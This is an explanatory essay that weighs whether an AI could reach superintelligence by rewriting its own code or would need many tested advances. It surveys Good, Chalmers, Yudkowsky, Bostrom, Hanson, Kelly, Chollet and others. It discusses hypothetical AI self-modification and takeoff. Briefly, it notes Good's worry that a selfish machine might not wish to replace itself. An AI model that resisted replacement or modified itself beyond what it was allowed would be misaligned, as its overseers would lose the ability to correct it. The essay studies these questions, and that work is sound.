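# Could an AI reach superintelligence by rewriting its own code, or would it need many tested advances?

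## What it would mean for an AI to improve itself into superintelligence

In recursive self-improvement, an AI builds or becomes a better AI, which is then better at making the next improvement. Writers have argued since the 1960s about whether this could lead to superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some think an AI that can redesign itself could work out a much better design by reasoning, perhaps after one decisive insight, and that superintelligence would soon follow. Others doubt that such an insight exists. They think superintelligence would come from many separate advances, and that humans and AIs alike would have to test each one to know whether it works.

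### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", now the general name for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI.

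Good wrote little about how the machine would improve itself, and what he did write has little to do with rewriting code. Three years before the 1965 paper, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, explaining to it how it was built, and then having it work on a successor that would be bigger and much cheaper for its size. Because a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, he suggested letting it improve itself by becoming larger or, in the 1965 paper, by acquiring new equipment. He also expected the builders of the first ultraintelligent machine to find the right design by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". So the founding text of the subject does not claim that reasoning alone would be enough. Good's dates were badly off. He guessed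 1978 in the earlier essay, and in the later paper he thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but his argument does not depend on these dates.

The philosopher David Chalmers later analyzed the argument step by step in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts with a machine somewhat more intelligent than its maker. If a more intelligent designer can always build a correspondingly more intelligent machine, then this machine can build a successor more intelligent than itself by the same margin, the successor can do likewise, and enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. The argument depends almost entirely on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because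 more intelligent systems need not be better designers, or because returns diminish.

Whether repeated self-improvement leads to superintelligence depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth successor is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine, on whatever scale the 10 percent is measured. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains never stop, but even compounded forever they leave the machine only about 21 percent above its starting point. Good's premises do not determine which case would occur. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known advocate of a rapid explosion, later framed the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question about the returns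 on reinvesting intelligence in itself.

### What there is to rewrite

The idea of an AI editing its own program also comes from Yudkowsky. In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI*, he claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. According to *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, such a program would probably start with minimal intelligence and pass the human level over many rewrites, without human intervention. Chalmers allows that this self-improvement could in principle start below the human level, but he finds it far from obvious that less intelligent systems would be capable of it.

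The idea of an AI improving itself by rewriting its own code fits a program whose abilities are in its code. If a programmer improves the search routine of a hand-written chess program, it plays better the next time it runs. But a present-day coding assistant is built around a large neural network, and most of what it can do is stored in the network's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. A training program produces those weights. It sets how the layers of the network connect, feeds in the training data (text, and increasingly tasks with a score attached), and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. Another, much simpler program runs the finished network for users by loading the weights and doing the multiplications. The scaffold, an ordinary program around the model, gives it prompts, tools and memory.

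Suppose the assistant had permission to change any of these. It would gain rather little by rewriting the code that runs the finished network. If the new version does the same multiplications more efficiently, the same answers come sooner and cost less. The speed is still useful, since a faster assistant gets through more research in a day. If the new version does different multiplications, the answers will usually get worse, because training fitted the weights to the original multiplications.

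A better design would have to go into the training code, and editing that code doesn't change the existing model. A new network architecture has no trained weights, and a new learning rule has no effect until it is used in training. Either change requires running the training program again, which for the largest models takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Better training data also improves only a model that trains on it, although a short round of further training on an existing model is sometimes enough. Chalmers described this in outline in 2010, writing that if people produce an AI by machine learning, the way to extend it is to improve the learning algorithm and lengthen the learning process.

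No one can tell how much an edit will help just by reading the code, because existing theory is too weak to predict how a given change will affect what a large network learns. Researchers therefore train a small model with the change and another without it, give both the same tests, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes, where some gains shrink or vanish. Experimental compute is the computing power they use for these trials, not for training the final model or running it for users. Researchers often measure success by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs half the compute doubles it. A far more intelligent system might need fewer trials than people do, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how many fewer.

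A system with access to its own weights could overwrite them in seconds, but it would need to know which new values would improve it. *Recursive self-improvement is three different things*, a post on LessWrong, describes the mechanism people usually have in mind, in which research on what the inner parts of a network compute advances far enough for a model to redesign its own thinking on purpose. The post treats this as the most uncertain kind of self-improvement, since nobody knows what level of ability would trigger it or how fast it would proceed.

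Scaffold edits are the exception to most of the above, because they take effect on the next run without any training. A better prompt, or a tool that lets the model test its code before submitting it, can help a model succeed at tasks it used to fail with the same weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a self-improving system as a pair, the frozen weights *W* and the changeable code *C* around them. It argues that frozen weights plausibly impose an ultimate ceiling, so that unbounded improvement requires new weights or a new architecture. The paper also warns against treating frozen weights as proof that a system will soon level off. An agent that can write itself new tools may keep expanding what it can do, and could improve for quite a while before reaching the ceiling. No one knows how high that ceiling is for any current model.

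### Four loops

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for different things. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two researchers at an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some writers use it for any feedback in which models' abilities help to improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce growth faster than exponential, or for improvement with no human involvement. The two researchers stopped using it as a technical term. They ask instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power.

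Four self-improvement loops recur in the debate, and it helps to distinguish them by what changes and who does the work.

A program can edit its own scaffold while the model inside stays fixed. *Recursive self-improvement is three different things* points out that coding agents already do a version of this, and that the obstacles are mostly engineering and integration, so progress can be quick and cheap. A research survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, also found that scaffold changes are faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

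A model can change its own weights by producing its own training examples or by attempting tasks and learning from the scores. Ren and colleagues describe this as the slower route, but one whose gains last longer and extend across many tasks. *SIA* (2026) observes that people usually still write the training procedure. The system in that paper revises both its scaffold and its weights, but people must first give it a task and a verifier, which automatically checks its answers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, and argues that a self-improvement loop is only as good as its automatic substitute for human judgement. Changing one's own weights and editing one's own scaffold are both self-modification, the narrower case in which a system alters its own code, weights or surrounding tools.

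An AI can also design its successor instead of modifying itself. It writes new training code, chooses the data and runs the training to produce a different model. This loop is the closest to Good's argument. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes it as an AI designing the next version, which then designs the one after that. Aguirre stresses that the work gets faster as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people.

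Finally, AI can speed up human researchers, who still decide what to try and what to keep. The computer scientist John Thickstun of Cornell told the same reporters that this has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. There is no sharp line between this kind of help and AI designing its own successor, and companies are moving from the first toward the second. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude now leads 26 percent of its model research and development, under human supervision. In *What do people mean by recursive self-improvement*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant mentions the argument that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is an early and partial case because it writes most of the code that goes into improving Claude Code, and then asks how small the human role must be before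 it fully counts. Claude Code is largely a scaffold, so improving it does not by itself improve the model inside.

The loops run into different obstacles. For AI that does or assists research on new models, *Recursive self-improvement is three different things* lists computing power, data, ideas that adding workers may not produce, organisational overhead, and testing time. A reader replied that the same list applies to scaffold editing. That seems only partly right, because a scaffold edit also needs a test but doesn't need a training run first.

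Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes ordinary self-improvement from the recursive kind, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. Running a loop many times does not make it recursive in this full sense. A model that trains itself on geometry problems may become excellent at geometry but no better at designing training methods. Its next round of training would then be designed no better than the last.

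### One advance or many, reasoning or experiment, fast or slow

People who disagree about self-improvement may disagree about how many advances separate present systems from superintelligence, whether an AI could find those advances by reasoning alone or would need experiments, or how fast they could arrive. A "fast takeoff" means going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in days to months, rather than years or decades.

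Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A single decisive advance might turn up by accident in an experiment and then take years of chip-building to exploit. A long series of advances might need no experiments at all, as when a mathematician proves forty lemmas on the way to a theorem. The number of steps is also a poor guide to the total time. Forty-nine generations of improvement take seven weeks if each lasts a day, and over twenty-four years if each lasts six months.

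But the need for experiments affects how quickly an AI could improve itself, as a change to one of Chalmers's examples shows. He imagines machines that take two years of their own thinking time to design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. In calendar time, the generations take two years, then one, then six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop this growth before it reached infinity. His example counts only thinking time. If every generation also needed a month of training and testing, and that month did not shrink as the designers sped up, the infinite series would no longer fit into any finite time. After the first few years, each generation would take about a month, however quickly the machines thought.

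A month per generation would still be very fast by the standards of human research, so someone could accept most of what the sceptics say about experiments and still expect a fast takeoff. Suppose superintelligence needs 200 separate advances, each of which must be tested. A field that makes ten a year would take twenty years. *Recursive self-improvement is three different things* describes AI help that cuts research cycles from months to weeks. If that means a fourfold speed-up, the twenty years become five, which is quick but not a fast takeoff. A fortyfold speed-up would cut the total to six months without any decisive insight, but it would require enough chips to run the trials for all 200 advances in that time. The METR researchers count limits on experiments and computing power among the things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they do not find the evidence for any of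 these limits overwhelming, and they do not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

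## The case that an AI could get there by reasoning and rewriting its own code

Most of the case for a rapid rise through self-improvement comes from Yudkowsky, Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky set out his version in a series of blog posts in 2008, the year of his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, expected AI to develop gradually through many inventions by many people. Chalmers put the argument in inductive form in 2010, and Bostrom gave it a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014). None of them lists exactly these premises, but taken together their arguments come to this:

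1. People will build an AI that is about as good as they are at designing AI.
2. This AI will be able to change whatever its own abilities depend on, or build a successor that includes the change.
3. It will find good changes mostly by thinking, with far fewer experiments than human researchers need.
4. Each improvement will help enough with the next one that improvements keep coming until the AI is far beyond human level.
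5. Each round of improvement will take little time.

If all five premises are true, a fast takeoff follows. The argument depends most on premise 4, about returns, which both Yudkowsky and Chalmers call the key issue. An AI could rewrite itself freely and still level off, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains. If the premise about experiments is false, an AI might still reach superintelligence, but it would have to run a great many tests, which would limit its speed.

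### Improving the improver

An AI that writes a chess program is no more capable afterwards than it was before. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that designing a better way to store and retrieve memories looks like the same kind of task, but if the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one and start its next problem with a better memory. It has then improved the optimiser, the system that does the improving, rather than a separate object. In his view, people have never done this to any great extent. Agriculture and science made human societies far more productive, but human brains kept the same basic design.

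One of the 2008 posts, *Hard Takeoff*, explains the difference with compound interest. If the owner of a bond spends the interest, the total paid out grows at a constant rate, *y = mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the total grows exponentially because it grows in proportion to its current size, *dy/dt = my*.

A loop of this kind doesn't guarantee growth. In the discussion under another of the posts, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky wrote that most AIs would not take off, and gave the self-optimising compiler as an example. An optimising compiler turns a program into a faster one that behaves the same way. If it compiles itself, it will run faster, but it still applies the same optimisations, so a second pass produces no further improvement.

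Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that what matters is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking an AI gets back when it puts thinking into better algorithms, faster processors or more hardware. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006 and doubled its neutron level every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came from fission products that took time to break down. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

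Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about minds, but the wait for a training run in modern AI resembles the reactor's delayed neutrons. His explosive scenario requires an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, without first building new chip factories. An AI can do this after editing its scaffold, but a change to the training code produces no gains to reinvest until the next training run finishes.

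He then describes the effects of low, moderate and high returns. With *k* below 1, good ideas run out so fast that a million AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only slightly more than one would. With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy and no single system gets far ahead of the rest, a view he roughly attributes to Hanson. With *k* well above 1, one system quickly improves itself past everyone else.

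Yudkowsky expects high returns partly because he thinks moderate ones would be a coincidence. He argues in *Hard Takeoff* that if an AI feeds its output back into its own design, the process should either peter out or run away, and only a very particular law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow. A commenter objected that the growth rate *m* in the equation can take any value, with no line between slow and fast. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint from another reader with an analogy. An astronomer can know that an asteroid must pass through a small gap to hit the Earth without being able to predict its path, and he argued that the human timescale is likewise a small target among all the possible speeds.

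That answer is weak because the process is tied to human timescales. As one of his readers pointed out, people do all the early work on the AI, and it would depend on the human economy for its parts for some time afterwards. Chip deliveries and training runs would set the pace, so it would be no coincidence if the process started at human speed.

Chalmers's version relies on the proportionality thesis. His argument has the form of a mathematical induction, so the thesis has to hold at every step on the way to superintelligence. Chalmers supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design ability relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest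 days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's formula splits the question in two:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the effort's quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to improve the system by one more unit.

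A worked example shows how much a system's growth in intelligence depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence *I* of 1, does all its own research, and has optimisation power equal to its intelligence. Recalcitrance also starts at 1, so the system initially gains intelligence at a rate of one unit a year. The table gives the results for four assumptions about what happens to recalcitrance as the system improves.

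| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Time to double | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | *dI/dt = I*² | 6 months | just under 12 months |
| Stays constant | *dI/dt = I* | about 8 months | about 7 years |
| Rises as √*I* | *dI/dt* = √*I* | about 10 months | about 61 years |
| Rises as *I* | *dI/dt* = 1 | 12 months | 999 years |

If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, growth is linear, because the system's growing ability only just keeps up with the growing difficulty. Doubling takes between six months and a year in every case, but reaching 1,000 takes anywhere from under a year to almost a millennium, so someone watching the first doubling would struggle to tell which case they were in.

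Bostrom expects optimisation power to increase during the takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter, explains that the increase should quicken after a "crossover" point, when most of the effort to improve the AI comes from the AI itself. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one. He defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, and a moderate one as lasting months or years.

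Bostrom also models a takeoff that takes 18 months. Outside researchers contribute a constant effort, the AI contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before the end of month 18, and at 18 months becomes infinite in the equation, which is impossible for a physical system. These figures match an AI that starts out contributing as much as the outside researchers do. Growth is faster than exponential because recalcitrance falls; if it stayed constant, growth would be only exponential. Bostrom bases the falling recalcitrance on the historical doubling of computing capacity, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort. Thorstad disputes that reading of the history.

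Besides the model, Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance could be low. An AI might run on more or faster hardware, or learn from much more text, such as the whole Library of Congress. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* found this part weak, arguing that spare hardware and text had probably been used up already and that each could give a boost only once. The objection about text has become stronger, since developers now train their models on much of what people have published. Bostrom also suggests that AI might be missing a single insight, which would lower recalcitrance far more than extra hardware or text.

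### How much evidence a reasoner needs

The best-known defence of the premise about experiments is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008. In it, humanity receives a signal from space at one bit per second. After about five hours, people notice that the message has begun to repeat approximately. They divide it into groups of 32 bits and find that each group differs in only a few bits from its neighbours and from the groups 512 places away. This looks like a picture with 512 points to a row, and they guess that each point has four colours of eight bits each. They soon find that the picture changes less from left to right than from top to bottom, which a flat image should not do, and they start working out what kind of world would produce it. The humans stand for an AI that thinks much faster than its makers.

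According to a summary written for the LessWrong wiki, Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but was still extremely inefficient in absolute terms, and a large enough team of experts could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky went further, writing that a perfect reasoner would be considering general relativity by the third webcam frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that this claim is wrong, or at least misleading.

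Such claims rest on the idea that a little evidence can rule out many hypotheses. One bit of evidence can cut a set of equally likely hypotheses in half, so twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one hypothesis in a million. Three uncompressed frames from an old webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels, hold about 22 million bits. But almost all of those bits describe details such as the colour of the apple and the light in the room. Relativity changes the apple's fall by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to record. A perfect reasoner might still think of relativity, but it couldn't use the frames to tell relativity from Newton's theory.

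The same distinction applies to AI research. *Hard Takeoff* lists experimental data that people already have but use poorly among the resources an AI could exploit. An AI might read every published training result and the records of all its developer's failed runs, and notice patterns that nobody had seen, which could spare it many experiments. The records would help less with a new architecture at a scale nobody has tried, because they may contain no evidence of how it would perform.

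A commenter on the post broadened this objection, writing that an AI with internet access would have existing knowledge but would still have to test new hypotheses, as physicists do with the Large Hadron Collider. Another reader thought Yudkowsky was claiming only that people greatly overestimate how many observations an effective AI would need. If so, the two sides disagree about how many observations are needed, and the story doesn't help settle that. A program could do without tests altogether only if it could prove in advance that a change would help, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does in theory.

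Chess gives Yudkowsky better evidence that understanding can replace brute effort. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through huge numbers of positions. Such programs typically need exponentially more computing for steady gains in playing strength, whereas one reader says human players seem to improve roughly in line with their hours of study. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to Kasparov searching the regularities of chess while Deep Blue searched the raw tree of moves.

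Better programs can also make up for weaker hardware. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives the later program Deep Rybka 3 a rating about 500 points above Deep Blue's, though it performed about a fifth as many calculations per second. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer program's advantage, because a count of floating-point operations leaves out the work of Deep Blue's special-purpose chess chips. It is still good evidence for the value of ideas, but much weaker evidence that anyone could find them by thought alone, since chess programmers rely heavily on testing changes over many games.

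### The evidence from human evolution

The main evidence for high returns comes from biology. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains. They are three times the size expected for a primate as large as a human, and the prefrontal cortex is six times the expected size. Yudkowsky says humans and chimpanzees share 95 percent of their DNA. With these modest differences, humans developed science and cities. Evolution also did not seem to need ever greater effort to produce better brains. Yudkowsky notes that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argues that progress should have slowed if better minds were exponentially harder to find, and that a designer with insight should do at least as well as a blind process like evolution.

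He also thinks an AI could grow much faster than a brain. Hominid brains became about five times larger in some five million years, and *Hard Takeoff* contrasts this with an AI that spreads onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He adds that enlarging one brain is different from adding separate brains, since four chimpanzees do not make one human.

Yudkowsky also infers, more speculatively, from the same history that general intelligence may have a threshold, so that a mind becomes far more powerful once its "last gear" is in place. He says the evidence suggests this only lightly. Humans and chimpanzees have been evolving separately for long enough to accumulate many complex changes, and what looks like a single leap could be the sum of them.

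The fossil evidence supports only part of the five-premise case. It stops at the human level, so it cannot show that returns stay high beyond it. Yudkowsky argues that it would be odd for returns to fall off just there, which is reasonable but doesn't show how much further they stay high. Evolution also didn't progress by reasoning, but by testing every change on living animals over many generations. A person could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky infers from the fossils and still think that improving a mind takes a great deal of testing.

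Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an influential reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in their environment, where a talent for science would have done them little good. Simple changes might have made them much better at technology, but selection did not favor those changes. Once such abilities helped them survive and reproduce, evolution could make the easy changes in quick succession, and the result would look like a leap. AI developers want useful abilities from the start, so they should make the easy improvements as they go, and their progress should be smoother. Christiano still expected this progress to be fast by ordinary standards. He defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

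*Hard Takeoff* already allowed for a similar possibility, that the human leap might have come from a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity, which put existing brainpower to new uses. In that case, Yudkowsky conceded, AI development should not show the same discontinuity, though AI should become effective at an earlier stage than the evolutionary record suggests.

Defenders of a sudden jump can answer that developers improve only what they know how to measure. If the ability to do original research depends on something no one is measuring, developers are in much the same position as evolution was with chimpanzees, and could come across it just as suddenly. This answer was stronger in 2018 than it is now, because companies now train models directly on programming and research tasks, and scores have risen over many successive models. Christiano's reply weakens the evolutionary evidence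 for high returns less than it weakens the case for a sudden jump. He explains why the gains came suddenly, but fairly small changes to a brain still produced them.

### One missing insight

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also describes a way to superintelligence that needs no chain of improvements. Programmers might build nearly everything a general intelligence requires but lack one key insight for a long time. When somebody finally has it, the AI "might leapfrog from below to radically above human level" and skip the stages in between.

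The scenario makes sense if the parts of a mind depend on one another. A system could have a better memory than any person's, faster calculation and wider knowledge, yet achieve almost nothing on its own because it couldn't judge which of its ideas were worth pursuing. Its builders might improve its memory and calculation for ten years and see little benefit. If someone then supplied the missing judgement, all those improvements would take effect at once. The AI wouldn't have to rewrite itself for this to happen, and the programmers could find the insight by accident in an experiment rather than by pure thought.

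Thorstad objects that Bostrom is only restating the hope behind the theory. Thorstad accepts that superintelligence could be one software insight away, in which case a single programmer could set off an intelligence explosion. But he wants evidence that this is likely, and he finds none in Bostrom's book.

The best answer is that Bostrom's sentence is conditional. It describes what could happen if the lack of one insight were delaying everything else, which is possible because the parts depend on each other. So slow progress up to the human level would not guarantee slow progress past it. But this gives no reason to think that one missing insight is the cause of the delay, so Thorstad is right about the likelihood.

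Supporters have to look elsewhere for that evidence. They can cite the possible "last gear" in human evolution, though Yudkowsky himself considers it only mildly suggestive. They can also cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human examples and overtook its predecessors within weeks. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could easily test itself millions of times.

Present systems also fit Bostrom's condition badly. He imagined an AI that would stay below the human level until it gained the last missing piece, then skip the intermediate stages. Language models have been in those stages for years, better than most people at some kinds of intellectual work and worse at others. Someone could still argue that the models lack one decisive ability, perhaps to keep learning from experience after training. Answering Thorstad's objection would then require evidence that adding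 that ability would make a system better than the best humans at nearly everything, rather than just remove one of several weaknesses.

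## The case that superintelligence needs many tested advances

Most sceptics of a rapid takeoff accept that machines could one day far exceed people. What they doubt is that a machine could get there by thinking about its own design. At its strongest, their argument goes like this:

1. General ability has many parts, including particular skills, stores of knowledge and ways of judging ideas.
2. No single discovery supplies all of them.
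3. Researchers, human or artificial, can find most of the parts only by trying things out, in the world or on computers.
4. So a system that only thought about its design would run out of changes it could trust, and would stall until it ran some tests.

Many sceptics also conclude that superintelligence would arrive slowly. This conclusion requires a further premise about how long the tests take, which they defend less often than the rest of their argument.

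### Many parts, each of them small

The computer scientist Michael Littman gives a version of the first step in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*. He describes human intelligence as layers of interacting subsystems, most of them complex and hard to get right, and expects that getting one right would barely improve the whole system. If so, testing is difficult as well as necessary, because a model with one more correct part might score almost the same as a model without it, and a researcher could easily discard the part. Littman's view is also compatible with Bostrom's missing insight, since parts that do little separately might do a great deal once the last one is in place.

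Hanson's version comes from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, in which they disagreed about the lessons of EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made, but that it lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a huge number of possibilities. Lenat himself decided that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated architecture, the basic design of the system. He went on to build Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge entered by hand, hoping that a program would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called Lenat's view reasonable and said it would make "architecture-based fooms" less plausible ("foom" was the debaters' word for a sudden takeoff). An AI that gave itself a better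 architecture would still have to acquire the knowledge it lacked.

In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He expects intelligence to resemble living things and industries, which improve through "lots of little things", even though academics like to reduce their subjects to a few simple principles. He reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that several modest changes to the brain, with no clear difference in architecture, made language and cultural evolution possible. Yudkowsky used the same history as evidence that small changes to a brain can have enormous effects. The two readings are compatible, but Hanson's adds that much of the effect came through culture, which took a long time to accumulate.

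When MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] I Heart CYC*, reposted Hanson's argument for discussion, one reader replied that humans start with a set of instructions smaller than some existing software and learn almost everything they know during their lives. A commenter in the original discussion on Overcoming Bias pointed out that children also act on the world and see what happens, and that much of their intelligence grows out of this. The example of a child therefore suggests that a good learner needs little built-in knowledge, but it doesn't show that the learner could do without experiments.

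Later developments have partly settled this dispute. Hanson expected AIs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. Instead, developers trained language models directly on enormous quantities of ordinary writing. Lenat was right about how much an AI has to know but wrong about how it would learn it. This affects how fast an AI could improve itself, because a new model can now learn in weeks or months of training what Lenat's staff would have needed lifetimes to type in, provided somebody has already written it down.

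### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the third step its best-known defence in *Thinkism*, published on The Technium in late 2008. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was fairly confident that people could build a machine smarter than themselves, quite possibly before 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the day after it appeared. He argued that no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the data it would need do not exist yet and must come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations would help, he acknowledged, but checking them against real processes would take as long as those processes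 do.

Kelly's examples fit medicine and physics better than AI research. More or faster chips can shorten a training run, up to a point, but they can't make a cell divide faster. His argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a superintelligence would cure ageing in a week than against the claim that an AI could improve itself quickly. For AI research, it supports only the weaker claim that the designer has to wait some time for results.

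*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post written in reply, divides the question into how much evidence a given mind needs to reach a conclusion and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to. On evidence, the post cites inventions that came late although all the ingredients were available. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. The post also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits.

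The balloon is good evidence that people overlook things a better thinker might notice. The Napoleon picture is weaker evidence, because the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. A few bits were enough to pick out one face from the many they remembered, but would not have revealed a stranger's face. Looking for a learning method that nobody has tried is closer to trying to work out the stranger's face.

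*Think Twice* lists four ways a superintelligence could speed up experimentation: run experiments faster, get more information from each, run many at once, and choose better ones to begin with. Laboratory robots can already test 1,536 compounds at once. In the post's hypothetical example, a higher intelligence learns from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. All four are plausible, but running experiments in parallel saves time only when researchers don't need the result of one to design the next.

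*Think Twice* accepts that chemistry and biology have taken millions of experiments, and it does not claim that a superintelligence could do without testing. It disagrees with Kelly about how many experiments a superintelligence would need and how fast it could run them.

### Brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras library for programming neural networks, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems as well as a brain, so improving only the brain would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who never learned to read, would have achieved little by modern standards. Chollet thinks that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that such an AI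 will be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself. He adds that civilisation has long been improving its own tools, and that its progress has been roughly linear.

Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet had denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world presents only a small and orderly selection of those problems. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss this probability of landing heads:

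(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at one half before any tosses, and at 151/227, or about 67 percent, after 150 heads and 75 tails. A program that always predicts 73 percent will do slightly better on a coin with exactly that bias and worse on almost any other. Laplace's rule is more general because it can learn any bias, but it cannot detect that a coin is strictly alternating between heads and tails, which a person would notice. So some methods are more general than others in the actual world, and the no free lunch theorem gives no reason to think that humans are the most general, so it does not establish Chollet's conclusion.

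The argument about surroundings is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky grants that any mind needs some experience, but he argues that it doesn't follow that a mind needs so much experience that it slows everything down. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go far better than any human in three days. This is a good answer to the claim that high ability requires a long upbringing in human culture, but it does little to rebut the claim that ability requires testing, since every game the program played against itself was a test. Those tests were also much cheaper and had clearer results than a trial of a new AI design.

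Yudkowsky also argues that one mind could outdo a civilisation. He cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated online under four strong players. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently, partly because speech is so slow, and that an AI would not have this handicap. But the crowd could contribute only more thinking, because everyone was looking at the same board. Thousands of researchers also contribute results from thousands of different experiments, and one brilliant mind would have to run those experiments itself or get the results from the researchers.

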